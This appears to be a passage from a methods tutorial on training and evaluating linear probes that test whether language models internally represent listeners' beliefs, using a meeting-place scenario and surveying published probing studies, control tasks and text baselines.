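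The safest approach is to read every layer at the chosen tokens and report the score at each one. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can read layers at regular intervals, as Li and colleagues did, searching every third layer in their smaller models and every sixth in the largest. Reading even four tokens at every layer of a 32-layer model gives 128 chances to find a high score by luck. The researcher should therefore fix the tokens in advance, choose the layer using one set of prompts and report the score on another.

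### The whole hidden state or a single head

Each layer adds two things to the residual stream. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes the information at the token itself. For token t and layer ℓ:

r(t, ℓ+1) = r(t, ℓ) + attention(t, ℓ) + MLP(t, ℓ)

Because r is a sum, information that one layer writes can remain available many layers later. A probe on the residual stream can therefore find Ben's belief regardless of which component wrote it. The disadvantage is that the residual stream also contains the current word, the planned message and any other information the model has accumulated.

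The output of a single attention head contains only what that head brought to the token at that layer, so a good score there is better evidence of how the information arrived. This is useful if the model retrieves beliefs through a few heads, and there is some evidence that it does. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that the component selecting between belief, reality and other contexts acts through a few heads in late layers. *Mechanist* (2026) identified "belief heads" in models from the Pythia and OLMo families. As Pythia-1B trained, changes in its ability to handle beliefs tracked the effect of disabling those heads.

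The residual stream is a better place to start than individual attention heads, because nobody knows which heads would matter when a model writes to Ben. If a probe succeeds on the residual stream, the researcher can then look at the heads in the layers just before the probe's score rises.

### Models that reason before they write

Some models write out their reasoning before the message. If that reasoning states the place Ben expects, a probe can recover the place from the text, even at the words of an identical message, because the message comes after the reasoning.

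The cleanest token to read is therefore the last one before the reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used this token to test whether a model's answer to a yes-or-no question was already present before it reasoned. For each layer, the method takes the difference between the average hidden state that led to "yes" and the average that led to "no". It then measures how closely the hidden state from a new question points in the direction of that difference. For Ben, the two averages should come from prompts in which he expects the café and prompts in which he expects the library, grouped by what he believes rather than by what the model goes on to write.

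A null result here would be especially weak evidence, because a model that can reason in text has less need to work out Ben's belief in advance. The researcher can follow the reasoning by reading the activations at the end of each step, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) did for quantities such as the number of brackets still open. The most useful steps are those before the reasoning first states what Ben expects. Later steps are better for studying how the model uses what it has already written.

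Even before the place appears in the reasoning, a probe may detect that the model is about to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its reasoning. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe did no better than chance. One token before, it scored 0.857. The model may have settled on the answer in between, or the state may just have contained the next word. The paper also reports a setting where this didn't happen. Its remedy is to train a second probe at the same token to predict which candidate the model will mention next. In the organiser's case, the reasoning will often mention both places, so the researcher can look at tokens where the model is about to mention the library but Ben expects the café.

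The researcher can also supply the start of the reasoning, such as "I should consider what Ben has been told." This sentence can lead the model to retrieve Ben's belief without stating it. Its words are the same in every prompt, so the researcher can read at its full stop, much as at the end of the fixed message. Because the sentence reminds the model to think about Ben, the researcher should compare the result with that from a neutral opening such as "I should choose one of the two messages."

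## Training a probe for each listener's belief

Once the researcher has chosen a token and a layer, each prompt gives one hidden state and three labels: where Ana expects to meet, where Ben expects to meet, and where the meeting will be. To train a probe for Ben's belief, the researcher looks for weights w and a constant b that bring p = σ(w · h + b) close to 1 when Ben expects the library and close to 0 when he expects the café. Logistic regression, the standard method, picks the values that give the smallest loss:

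L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

Here N is the number of training prompts, yᵢ is the label of prompt i, and pᵢ is the probe's output for it. The part in brackets penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if Ben expects the library, but 2.30 if he expects the café.

The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ, and it keeps the weights small. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers gives the probe 4,097 values to adjust, which is more than the 1,536 prompts in the organiser's full set. Without the penalty, such a probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random. A high score on the training prompts therefore doesn't show that the hidden state represents the listener's belief, and the researcher has to test the probe on other prompts.

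### Separate probes for Ana, Ben and the meeting place

The researcher trains three probes on the same hidden states, one each for Ana's belief, Ben's belief and the meeting place, and scores each probe against all three labels. The labels are independent in the balanced prompts, so a perfect probe for Ben's belief matches Ana's belief half of the time and the meeting place half of the time. Suppose instead that the probe matches Ben's belief in 85% of prompts and the meeting place in 65%. This would happen if it were always correct when Ben was right about the place but only 70% correct when he was wrong. The 85% score looks good, but the meeting place is influencing the probe's output.

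### Ana's belief and the addressee's belief

A fourth probe can predict the addressee's belief, which is Ana's when the model writes to Ana and Ben's when it writes to Ben. For example, Ana might expect the library and Ben the café in two prompts that differ only in the last instruction, "Write to Ana" or "Write to Ben". The label for Ana's belief is "library" in both prompts, but the label for the addressee's belief changes from "library" to "café".

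A probe for Ana's belief therefore tests whether the hidden state contains what one particular person believes, whoever the message is for. A probe for the addressee's belief tests whether the model has picked out the belief that matters for this message. A model could do either without the other, as two hypothetical hidden states show:

| What the hidden state contains | Linear probe for Ana's belief | Linear probe for the addressee's belief |
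|---|---|---|
| Ana's and Ben's beliefs, separately | 100% | 75% |
| Only the addressee's belief | 75% | 100% |

Both 75% scores depend on the prompts where Ana and Ben agree, because either belief gives the right answer there. When Ana and Ben disagree, both scores fall to 50%.

The second kind of hidden state is quite plausible at the last token before the message. If a model selects between listeners the way Steele and colleagues found it selects between a belief and reality, it may retrieve only the belief it needs. They also found that separate components select the belief and reality, and that these components point in nearly perpendicular directions. A model might likewise retrieve Ana's belief and Ben's in different ways, though nobody seems to have tested this.

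Training a probe only on prompts addressed to Ana and testing it on disagreement trials addressed to Ben can show whether it follows Ana's belief or the addressee's. Ana is the addressee in every training prompt, so the probe could learn either. On the test prompts, it will give Ben's belief every time if it follows the addressee and never if it follows Ana. If it gives Ben's belief about half the time, that would mean that what it learned doesn't carry over to Ben.

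### Predicting several beliefs at once

A joint probe predicts the whole combination of labels. Ana's belief, Ben's belief and the meeting place can combine in eight ways, and the probe has a separate list of weights for each:

P(k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

P(k | h) is the probability the probe gives to combination k, and j runs over all eight combinations. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The joint probe shows which combinations the hidden states fail to distinguish. For example, we can see whether the probe confuses the two listeners when they disagree.

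But a joint probe can also succeed where separate probes rightly fail. Take again a hidden state that contains only the meeting place and the planned message, as two numbers. A linear probe for Ben's belief scores 50% on it, because it can't multiply them. The four combinations of Ben's belief and the meeting place, however, give four different pairs of numbers:

| Ben expects | Meeting is at | Number for the message | Number for the place |
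|---|---|---|---|
| library | library | +1 | +1 |
| library | café | −1 | −1 |
| café | library | −1 | +1 |
| café | café | +1 | −1 |

A joint probe can assign each pair its own weights and get all four right. Reading Ben's belief off the probe's answers would then give a score of 100%, even though the hidden state contained nothing about Ben except a plan for what to send him.

This problem goes away if the joint probe predicts only the two listeners' beliefs and not the meeting place. A similar one remains when the model writes a single message for both listeners. That message has to send Ana and Ben to different places without naming a place or a person, which is impossible if they both expect the same place. In that case, the right message is "I need to write to you separately". A plan to write that message implies that their beliefs match, so a joint probe could combine the plan with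 Ana's belief to recover Ben's. The separate probes should therefore be the main evidence.

Something of this kind may have happened in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Their joint probe predicted both whether a statement was true and whether it was true according to the character, such as Noor, the barista whose milk was swapped. It could have done so from two simpler facts: whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap. Over 100 random splits of the data, the joint probe's accuracy on its best attention head averaged 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Every correct joint answer includes a correct answer about the character's view, so the probe was right about that view at least 79.0% of the time. Yet the same head wasn't among the ten best for the separate probe of the character's view, which averaged between 76.5% and 78.3%. The two probes use the same numbers, so the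 joint probe's advantage probably comes from how it could combine them.

### What published probes have found

Zhu and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They used stories from a collection called BigToM and trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads at the last token. In their main result, some middle-layer heads exceeded 80% for the character's view. Averaged over the 100 splits, the best head scored 78.3%, compared with 97.8% for the facts. Some heads also did much better on one kind of story. One scored 82.9% when the character had seen the change and 70.5% when the character had missed it, so an average over both would hide its lower score on missed changes, the cases that matter most for Ben.

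Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy overall. The attention heads that worked well on BigToM also tended to work well on ToMi, whose stories have a different format. The correlation between accuracies on the two datasets was 0.86. The joint probe's weights were then used to steer the model.

Their models were all small and instruction-trained. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto et al., peer-reviewed version November 2025) applied the same approach to the residual stream of 12 models from two older families, Pythia and Llama-2. Probes for the facts reached 95% even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Probes for the character's view varied much more between models, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is similar in size but was trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Instruction training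 and similar fine-tuning raised the score by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and 26 points in a similarly sized Pythia model, but made little difference in the largest Llama-2.

Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompts in four ways without changing the correct answers. They put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or spelled out what the character believed at the start. The first three changes generally lowered the scores for the character's view. The researchers had expected specifying the end of the story to help, since a statement can be true at the start and false later. Only spelling out the initial belief improved the scores. The probes for the facts stayed accurate throughout, at around 95% even with the irrelevant statement.

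This brittleness seriously weakens any claim that the model represents Ben's belief. A probe that works with only one layout may have found a feature of the layout, so the researcher should train it on one version of the prompts and test it on another. The improvement from stating the initial belief is also weak evidence, because the probe may have detected the added words instead of a representation of the belief.

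Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended the method to models that handle video. Their dataset, GridToM, shows two agents moving around three rooms, with a door that can hide events from one of them. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads from the middle layers to the last distinguished correct from incorrect beliefs, while the earliest layers did not. However, some of the incorrect examples differed in whose perspective the video showed, so a probe could partly have been detecting that difference. They also used only 148 samples to train and validate the probes, including 37 for validation. If 1,024 heads with no information each made 37 independent guesses, the best head would probably get at least 28 right, or 76%. Heads that look promising on so few samples therefore need to be checked on new ones.

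The closest study to the organiser's situation is an unreviewed blog post, *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, in which Kamdar (2025) tested whether a model represents what its user believes. A second model played users who believed, rejected or were unsure about one of 121 claims, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each user expressed a view indirectly, talked about other subjects for three to six turns, and then asked a neutral question. At the end of that question, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the user's view 81.7% of the time for claims left out of training, while random guessing would score about 33%. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 57.9%.

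Kamdar then blocked attention from the last token to the words in which the user had originally expressed the view, and retrained the probes. Accuracy for the user's view fell to 38–40%, while a separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. This suggests that the model retrieved the user's view when it was needed, much as in the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues described. The directions that separated believers from doubters differed quite a lot between claims, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 (1 would mean identical directions). Steering the model along them gave no reliable results. A probe for where Ben expects to meet may therefore transfer poorly to other subjects, such as when he expects to arrive.

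None of these studies has two listeners. The characters in BigToM and GridToM never read anything the model writes. The user in Kamdar's study does, but is the only listener, so the user's belief and the addressee's belief are always the same. None of the studies probed the model's hidden states while it was choosing a message to suit what somebody believed.

### Keeping whole scenarios out of training

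How a researcher divides prompts between training and testing can decide the result. Suppose a researcher writes 40 scenarios, each with its own listener. Twenty listeners expect the library and 20 expect the café. The researcher rewords each scenario ten times to get 400 prompts, then trains a probe on a random 320 and tests it on the other 80. Almost every listener in the test prompts also appears in the training prompts, so a probe that has learned only which name goes with which place (Dmitri with the library, Elif with the café) scores close to 100%. If the researcher instead leaves eight whole scenarios out of training and tests on those, the names in the test are new, and such a probe scores about 50%.

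The organiser's prompts pair every name with both beliefs, so the probe can't infer a belief from the name alone. But a random split would still put the sentence "The organiser agreed with Ben on the café, not the library" in both the training and test sets, and the probe would only have to recognise it. Holding out whole scenarios tests the probe on new names and circumstances. Kamdar followed the same rule by splitting the data by claim.

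A random split can also make a probe look worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues found scores below 50% in the early layers, and noted that Zhu and colleagues' code had raised all such scores to 50%. They attributed the low scores to overfitting, since the scores rose to chance when they stopped training after fewer than ten steps. This can happen when closely related prompts are split between the training and test sets. Suppose an early layer contains only the words of a statement and whether Noor sees the milk swap, and the probe trains on three of the four cases in her story. "The pitcher contains almond milk" is true according to Noor if she sees the swap. It becomes false for her if "almond" is changed to "oat", or if she misses the swap. A linear probe adds these two effects and predicts that with both changes the statement is certainly false for her, when it is true.

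How the data are split between training and testing sometimes makes little difference, but the researcher has to check. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses "belief" to mean the probabilities an ideal observer would give to the unseen states of a random process. It trained probes on random positions in a sequence and tested them on the remaining positions of that sequence. Tests on new sequences gave similar results, except for one type of process at some settings.

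Testing a probe on new scenarios only makes sense if the labels mean the same thing in all of them. If "library" is 1 and "café" is 0, "museum" has no correct label, and a probe would fail on new places even if the model represented Ben's belief perfectly. The set of 1,536 prompts has 12 pairs of places, which suits the behavioural check but not this probe. The simplest solution is to use the library and the café in every scenario and vary the names, the occasion and the wording. To test new places, the researcher can follow Zhu and colleagues and end each prompt with a statement such as "The meeting is at the museum", which the probe classifies as true or false according to Ben.

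New names raise the same difficulty, because a scenario about Dmitri and Elif has no label for Ana's belief. The researcher can instead define the labels by order of mention, training one probe for the first listener's belief and another for the second's. A probe for the addressee's belief needs no such change, since every prompt has an addressee.

### Choosing the layer and reporting the uncertainty

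To keep lucky layers from inflating the score, the researcher has to choose the layer and λ inside the training data. With 12 scenarios, the researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Set two scenarios aside.
2. Divide the other ten into five pairs. For each layer and each value of λ, train on four pairs and score the fifth, in rotation, and keep the layer and value with the best average.
3. Train a probe with those choices on all ten scenarios and score it once on the two set aside.
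4. Repeat with a different two set aside, until every scenario has had its turn.

The result is the average over the six rounds. The researcher should also report the layer chosen in each round, because large differences between rounds suggest that no layer stands out.

The interval around the result also has to reflect the number of scenarios. Suppose the probe scores 95% in six of the 12 scenarios and 65% in the other six, for an average of 80%. Its success clearly depends on the scenario, so the 1,536 prompts are not independent. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 12 scenarios at random from the 12, allowing repeats, and averaging their scores. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages run from 72.5% to 87.5%. Treating the prompts as independent would give a 95% interval from 78% to 82%, which is too narrow.

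Even this interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because 12 scenarios are few and the draws don't include the effect of training on different ones. Writing more scenarios would help much more than rewording the existing ones. Repeating the split many times doesn't solve the problem, because it narrows the interval without adding any stories. Zhu and colleagues' 95% interval for their best head on the character's view, 77.4% to 79.2%, comes from 100 splits of the same data.

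### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A probe can score well on new scenarios partly because of what it computes itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on their materials. To measure the probe's contribution, they proposed the control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure for parts of speech. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and then relabels the whole dataset accordingly, so that "walk" always has the same meaningless tag. The comparison with the real task is called selectivity:

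selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Every scenario uses the same 128 versions of the organiser's prompts. For a control task, the researcher can randomly label half of the versions 1 and the rest 0, and use the same labels in every scenario. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising particular combinations of beliefs, place, addressee and word order. If a linear probe scores 90% on Ben's belief and 55% on the control labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 35 points. If a neural network scores 98% and 95%, its selectivity is only 3 points. The network can learn almost any rule about the prompts, so its higher score on Ben's belief is weaker evidence that the language model represents that belief. Hewitt and Liang found that, in predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks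 with similar accuracy.

Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler control. They shuffled the labels across all the prompts, and their probes scored at chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeated such a shuffle ten times and averaged the results, which is sensible because a single shuffle can be unusually easy or hard. When the labels are completely shuffled, nothing a probe learns from the training prompts can help it on the test prompts, so even a very flexible probe scores about 50%. This control can therefore expose a mistake in the procedure, such as test prompts that also appear in training, but it is a poor test of the probe's flexibility.

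A control is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's reasoning will help the model solve a task. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The control probes use the same data splits and penalty as the real ones. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For the organiser, the equivalent control shuffles Ben's belief only among prompts with the same scenario, addressee and word order. If the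 probe still beats this control, those three things can't explain its score.

A probe's selectivity, the gap between its scores on a real task and a control task, is easy to overinterpret whether it is high or low. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags for words, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a hidden state can contain the information needed for a control task, in this case the word's identity, so a high control score isn't always due to the probe itself.

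A probe can be highly selective without detecting Ben's belief. If it detected only the word "café" in the sentence about Ben, it would still score perfectly on his belief and poorly on the arbitrary labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property in question, but that conclusion would be too strong for Ben's belief.

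## Comparing the probe with what the text and the answer reveal

If a probe recovers the addressee's belief in 80% of prompts, it may have found something the model worked out, or only information that any reader could find in the prompt. Testing the probe on arbitrary labels can't distinguish these cases, because the prompt states what Ben agreed to but doesn't contain the arbitrary labels. The researcher also needs to know how well a simple reader can identify the belief from the text alone, and how well the best possible reader can.

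Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls these two reference points the floor and the ceiling. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe scores at the floor, 1 when it scores at the ceiling, and negative when it scores below the floor. The scores can be accuracies, but when the target is a number instead of a category, Garg uses R², the share of the target's variation that a predictor explains.

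Garg tested the idea on small networks trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ, which the input doesn't state. On new data with more measurement error, the R² of a probe for the studies' combined weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so R² fell because the data were less informative, not because the representation had become worse.

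### The floor and ceiling for the sixteen cells

When the prompts state each agreement outright, a short program can always report what Ben expects by reading the place from his sentence. The floor for Ben's belief is then 100%, the same as the ceiling, so no probe score can show anything beyond the text. The addressee's belief leaves more room between the floor and the ceiling, because a reader has to combine what Ana expects, what Ben expects and who the message is for.

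Suppose a simple reader receives these facts and the actual place as four separate values, and logistic regression learns a weight for each. The addressee's name alone predicts nothing, since each person expects the library in half of the messages addressed to them. The actual place alone predicts nothing either. The two beliefs are equally useful, so they get equal weights and the other two values get zero. The reader is right in all eight cells where Ana and Ben expect the same place. In the eight where they disagree, the weighted beliefs cancel and it outputs 0.5, which amounts to a guess. Its average accuracy is therefore 50% on disagreement trials and 75% (12 of 16) overall.

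Logistic regression ends up guessing because its loss penalizes confident mistakes. A linear rule chosen only for accuracy can do better. For example, one rule gives two points if Ana expects the library, one point if Ben does, and one point if the message is to Ana. It predicts "library" if the total is at least three.

| Ana expects | Ben expects | Message to | Addressee expects | Points | Rule predicts |
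|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| library | library | Ana | library | 4 | library |
| library | library | Ben | library | 3 | library |
| library | café | Ana | library | 3 | library |
| library | café | Ben | café | 2 | café |
| café | library | Ana | café | 2 | café |
| café | library | Ben | library | 1 | café (wrong) |
| café | café | Ana | café | 1 | café |
| café | café | Ben | café | 0 | café |

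The rule fits seven of the eight combinations, or 87.5%, and no linear rule fits all eight. Among the disagreement rows, the two where the addressee expects the library total 4 points (3 + 1), and the two where the addressee expects the café also total 4 (2 + 2). These totals are equal however many points each fact is worth, because each pair contains each fact once. So no linear rule can put both rows of one pair above its threshold and both rows of the other below it. A reader that checks who the addressee is and then looks up that person's agreement scores 100%.

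Against the floor of 75%, a probe that scores 80% has a U of (80 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 0.2, so it recovers only one fifth of the headroom. The result depends on the floor:

| Simple reader | All prompts | Disagreement trials | Headroom recovered by a probe at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on the separate facts | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| Combines everything except the addressee | 75% | 50% | 20% |
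| Best linear rule on the separate facts | 87.5% | 75% | None (below the floor) |

The third reader is closest to Garg's definition, which limits what information a reader gets but not how the reader combines it. If we hide the instruction "Write to Ben", even a perfect reader must guess whenever Ana and Ben disagree. A probe that averages above 75% must therefore be using information about the addressee. The last row sets a stricter test. If a hidden state only listed the separate facts, no linear probe could exceed 87.5%, so a higher score suggests that the model has combined them. Even then, the researcher should also probe a copy of the network with random weights, because Garg notes that random networks can also support high accuracy.

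When there are several possible floors, researchers may be tempted to pick the one that makes the probe look best. Garg recommends stating what the simple reader gets before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors when no single one is the obvious choice.

The average over all prompts can also hide a difference between two probes. One might score 100% when the listeners agree and 60% when they disagree, while another scores 90% and 70%. With equal numbers of agreement and disagreement trials, both average 80%. On disagreement trials, where the floor is 50%, the first probe recovers 20% of the headroom and the second recovers 40%. The researcher should report disagreement trials separately.

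A probe can also score at the floor even when the hidden state adds a lot of information to what the simple reader has. Suppose the state contains a single number that is 0 when the listeners agree. When they disagree, it is +1 if the addressee expects the library and −1 if the addressee expects the café. A probe on this number is always right on disagreement trials and guesses on the rest, so it scores 75% and its U is 0. But a classifier that gets both this number and the two beliefs scores 100%. Training a classifier on the simple reader's facts and the hidden state together is called conditional probing. The classifier's gain over the simple reader also has to be divided by the headroom. In Garg's experiment with the studies, the gain and the headroom both roughly halved on the new data, and their ratio stayed at 0.95.

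Headroom can disappear for two reasons. First, the hidden factor may hardly affect the label. If Ana and Ben agreed in 90% of prompts, a reader that ignored the addressee would score 95%. Second, the prompt may not contain enough information. If 40% of the prompts left out whether Ben had joined the call where the place changed, even a perfect reader would have to guess in those, and the ceiling on accuracy for Ben's belief would fall to 80%.

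The prompts with dated events also leave room for a probe of Ben's own belief to outperform a simple text baseline. Ben expects Monday's place if he missed Tuesday's call and the other place if he joined it. Neither Monday's place nor his attendance predicts his belief on its own, so logistic regression on these two separate facts scores 50%, though the best linear rule fits three of the four combinations.

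### When the wording gives the answer away

The probes that Chen and colleagues trained in 2024 to recover users' attributes illustrate why a floor matters. The more accurate set scored 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests the model forms a detailed picture of its user. Viegas (2024), a co-author of the study, asked in a talk whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe for socioeconomic status predicts the user is wealthy. The probe may have detected what the model infers about the user, or only that a Rolls-Royce is expensive.

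In a reanalysis, Garg computed the missing floor with a classifier that used only short sequences from the text of the conversations, and none of the model's hidden states. It scored 0.92 to 0.98. The published scores of 0.94 to 0.98 all fell within the floor's 95% interval. The second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used for steering, scored below the floor's best estimate. The floor was just as high when the classifier used only the user's messages.

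The attribute was easy to classify from the text of these conversations because language models had role-played the users and written messages meant to reveal it. The classifier also learned some patterns specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

Garg seems right to conclude that the published accuracies neither establish that the model represents its user nor rule it out. If a user mentions their grandchildren, a human reader infers the user's age from the same words that a text classifier would use. The model may do so too, but with a floor of 0.95 the probe can score at most five points higher, and a one-point change in its score changes U by a fifth.

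Kamdar's probe for whether a user believed a claim had more room to improve on the word-frequency classifier, and it closed about 57% of the gap between that classifier's score and 100%. A better text classifier would reduce this percentage, since word frequencies ignore word order.

Training and testing on different kinds of prompts may increase the headroom, as it did in Garg's work on probes that earlier researchers had found could tell true statements from false ones. On statements comparing two numbers, the wording alone gave a floor of 0.97 to 0.99. But when Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. In the organiser example, the researcher can train both the probe and the text reader on prompts that state Ben's agreement, then test them on prompts with dated events. A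 text reader that has learned to find the agreed place will pick Monday's place, which is the one Ben expects only half the time.

The choice of label also matters in Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. A simple classifier that used who had placed each disc, but ignored the flips, scored 0.80 at labelling each square black, white or empty. A linear probe on a network trained on the game scored only 0.74. When the labels changed to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. The label for the addressee's belief is also relative, because it depends on who is being addressed.

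### Reading the model's answer

A model's output can contain more information than the words it writes. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the output margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared this margin with a probe. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 proposed conclusions to sets of logical premises. Half of the conclusions were valid and the other half each contained one change of meaning that made them invalid, but the model answered YES to all of them.

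The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe was tested on logical structures that were not in its training data.

| What the researcher reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.500 |
| The text, using a separate text encoder | 0.642 |
| The text, using the overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
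| The output margin | 0.887 |
| The hidden states, using a linear probe | 0.964 |

Most of the knowledge that seems hidden when only the first and last rows are compared was already in the output. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all 1,200, so the model always wrote YES. Subtracting one constant from the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave 81.4%, mostly by shifting the margin in the same way. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.010 and 0.008.

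The organiser's two messages begin with different words, so the researcher can compute a margin between "Come" and "The" at the last token before the message. Suppose a model always sends "Come to the place we agreed on", and its margin averages +5 when that message is right and +3 when it is wrong. This model fails the behavioural check, but its margin still depends on which message is right. Villuri and colleagues would treat this as a threshold problem. If the margin were at chance while a probe could predict the right message, the model would contain information that its answer didn't reflect. If both were at chance, the probe would add nothing. The probe in this comparison has to predict the right message, since Ben's belief alone doesn't determine which message is right.

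Anyone who knows the actual place can work out Ben's belief from a correct message, so when the model sends the right message 90% of the time, they can recover his belief 90% of the time. A linear probe with 80% accuracy is therefore less informative about what Ben expects than the model's messages are. The probe's result can still be worth reporting, because a linear probe can't multiply the message by the place, so it must have found the belief in another form. But the result isn't evidence that the model represents more about Ben's belief than can be worked out from its messages.

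Villuri and colleagues also tested how much the probe's score depended on the premises. The probe scored 0.962 with the right premises, 0.817 with none and 0.828 with premises from another problem. Much of its success came from the conclusion alone, perhaps because negated sentences often sound implausible. When invalid conclusions used the same words as a sentence but swapped the roles, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The researcher can similarly delete the sentence about Ben's agreement and run the probe on messages to Ben. Its accuracy should fall to 50% because the other facts are balanced.

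Another of their results suggests a problem with the proposal to replace the organiser's messages with codewords. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of words such as YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, which means it separated the cases almost perfectly but in reverse. A model that fails with codewords may therefore have identified the message Ben needs but matched it to the wrong codeword.

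The comparison is harder when the model writes freely. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a probe of the hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict labels, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible without a probe.

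### Controlling for the next token

A related possibility is that the probe has found only the model's predictions about the next token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested this with its random processes, where the probabilities of the next token follow from the ideal observer's belief about the unseen states:

p = ηM

Here η is the belief, M lists how likely each state is to produce each token, and p gives the next-token probabilities. In the Mess3 process, this calculation can be reversed. A hidden state that contained only p would be enough to recover η, so a linear probe could not show which of the two the model represents. In other processes, different beliefs can give the same p.

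The control is to predict the belief from the true next-token probabilities, and separately from their logarithms, then compare each R² with that of a probe on the hidden states. In two types of process, Wing and Strata, the hidden states predicted the belief better than both. In a third, Arch, they reliably did better than the logarithms, but for most models they did better than the probabilities in only about half of the settings. This rules out two specific explanations, though the probe could still be detecting some other feature that correlates with the belief.

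The organiser's prompts would resemble Mess3 if the meeting were always at the library. "Come" would then be the right first word exactly when Ben expected the library, so a probe for the next word would also predict his belief. Varying the actual place prevents this.

To check that this works in practice, the researcher can train a linear classifier on the model's log-probabilities for "Come", "The", "library" and "café", which should predict the addressee's belief no better than chance. If the model gives "café" a slightly higher probability whenever the addressee expects the café, the classifier will detect the difference, and the probe must beat its score too. The researcher should choose a few such tokens in advance rather than use the whole vocabulary, because a classifier trained on all the logits could recover nearly everything that a probe on the final hidden state could. The model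 computes its logits from that state, and its vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the state has numbers.

### Decoders that describe hidden states in sentences

A linear probe predicts only the label it was trained to predict. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions in ordinary language about the first model's hidden states. The researcher could give such a decoder the hidden state at the last token before the message and ask "Where does Ben expect the meeting to be?"

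In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce trained decoders to describe what Llama-3.1 models infer about their users. They wanted to recover the model's "revealed belief", which is what its replies imply about the user, whether or not it is true. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has revealed a belief that the user is Japanese. They built the training data from instructions that revealed something about a user, such as how often the person exercises, and kept only cases where the model's replies reflected it. This left 109,514 examples for the larger model.

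In real conversations, the decoder for the smaller model identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender. This is some evidence that the decoder recovers what the model infers and not just the user's actual gender. But the decoder and the replies could also agree because the same stereotyped cues in the conversation affected both. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) later restricted the decoder's input to a small set of active concepts. This version also recovered user attributes accurately, and did better overall than both the original method and asking the model directly.

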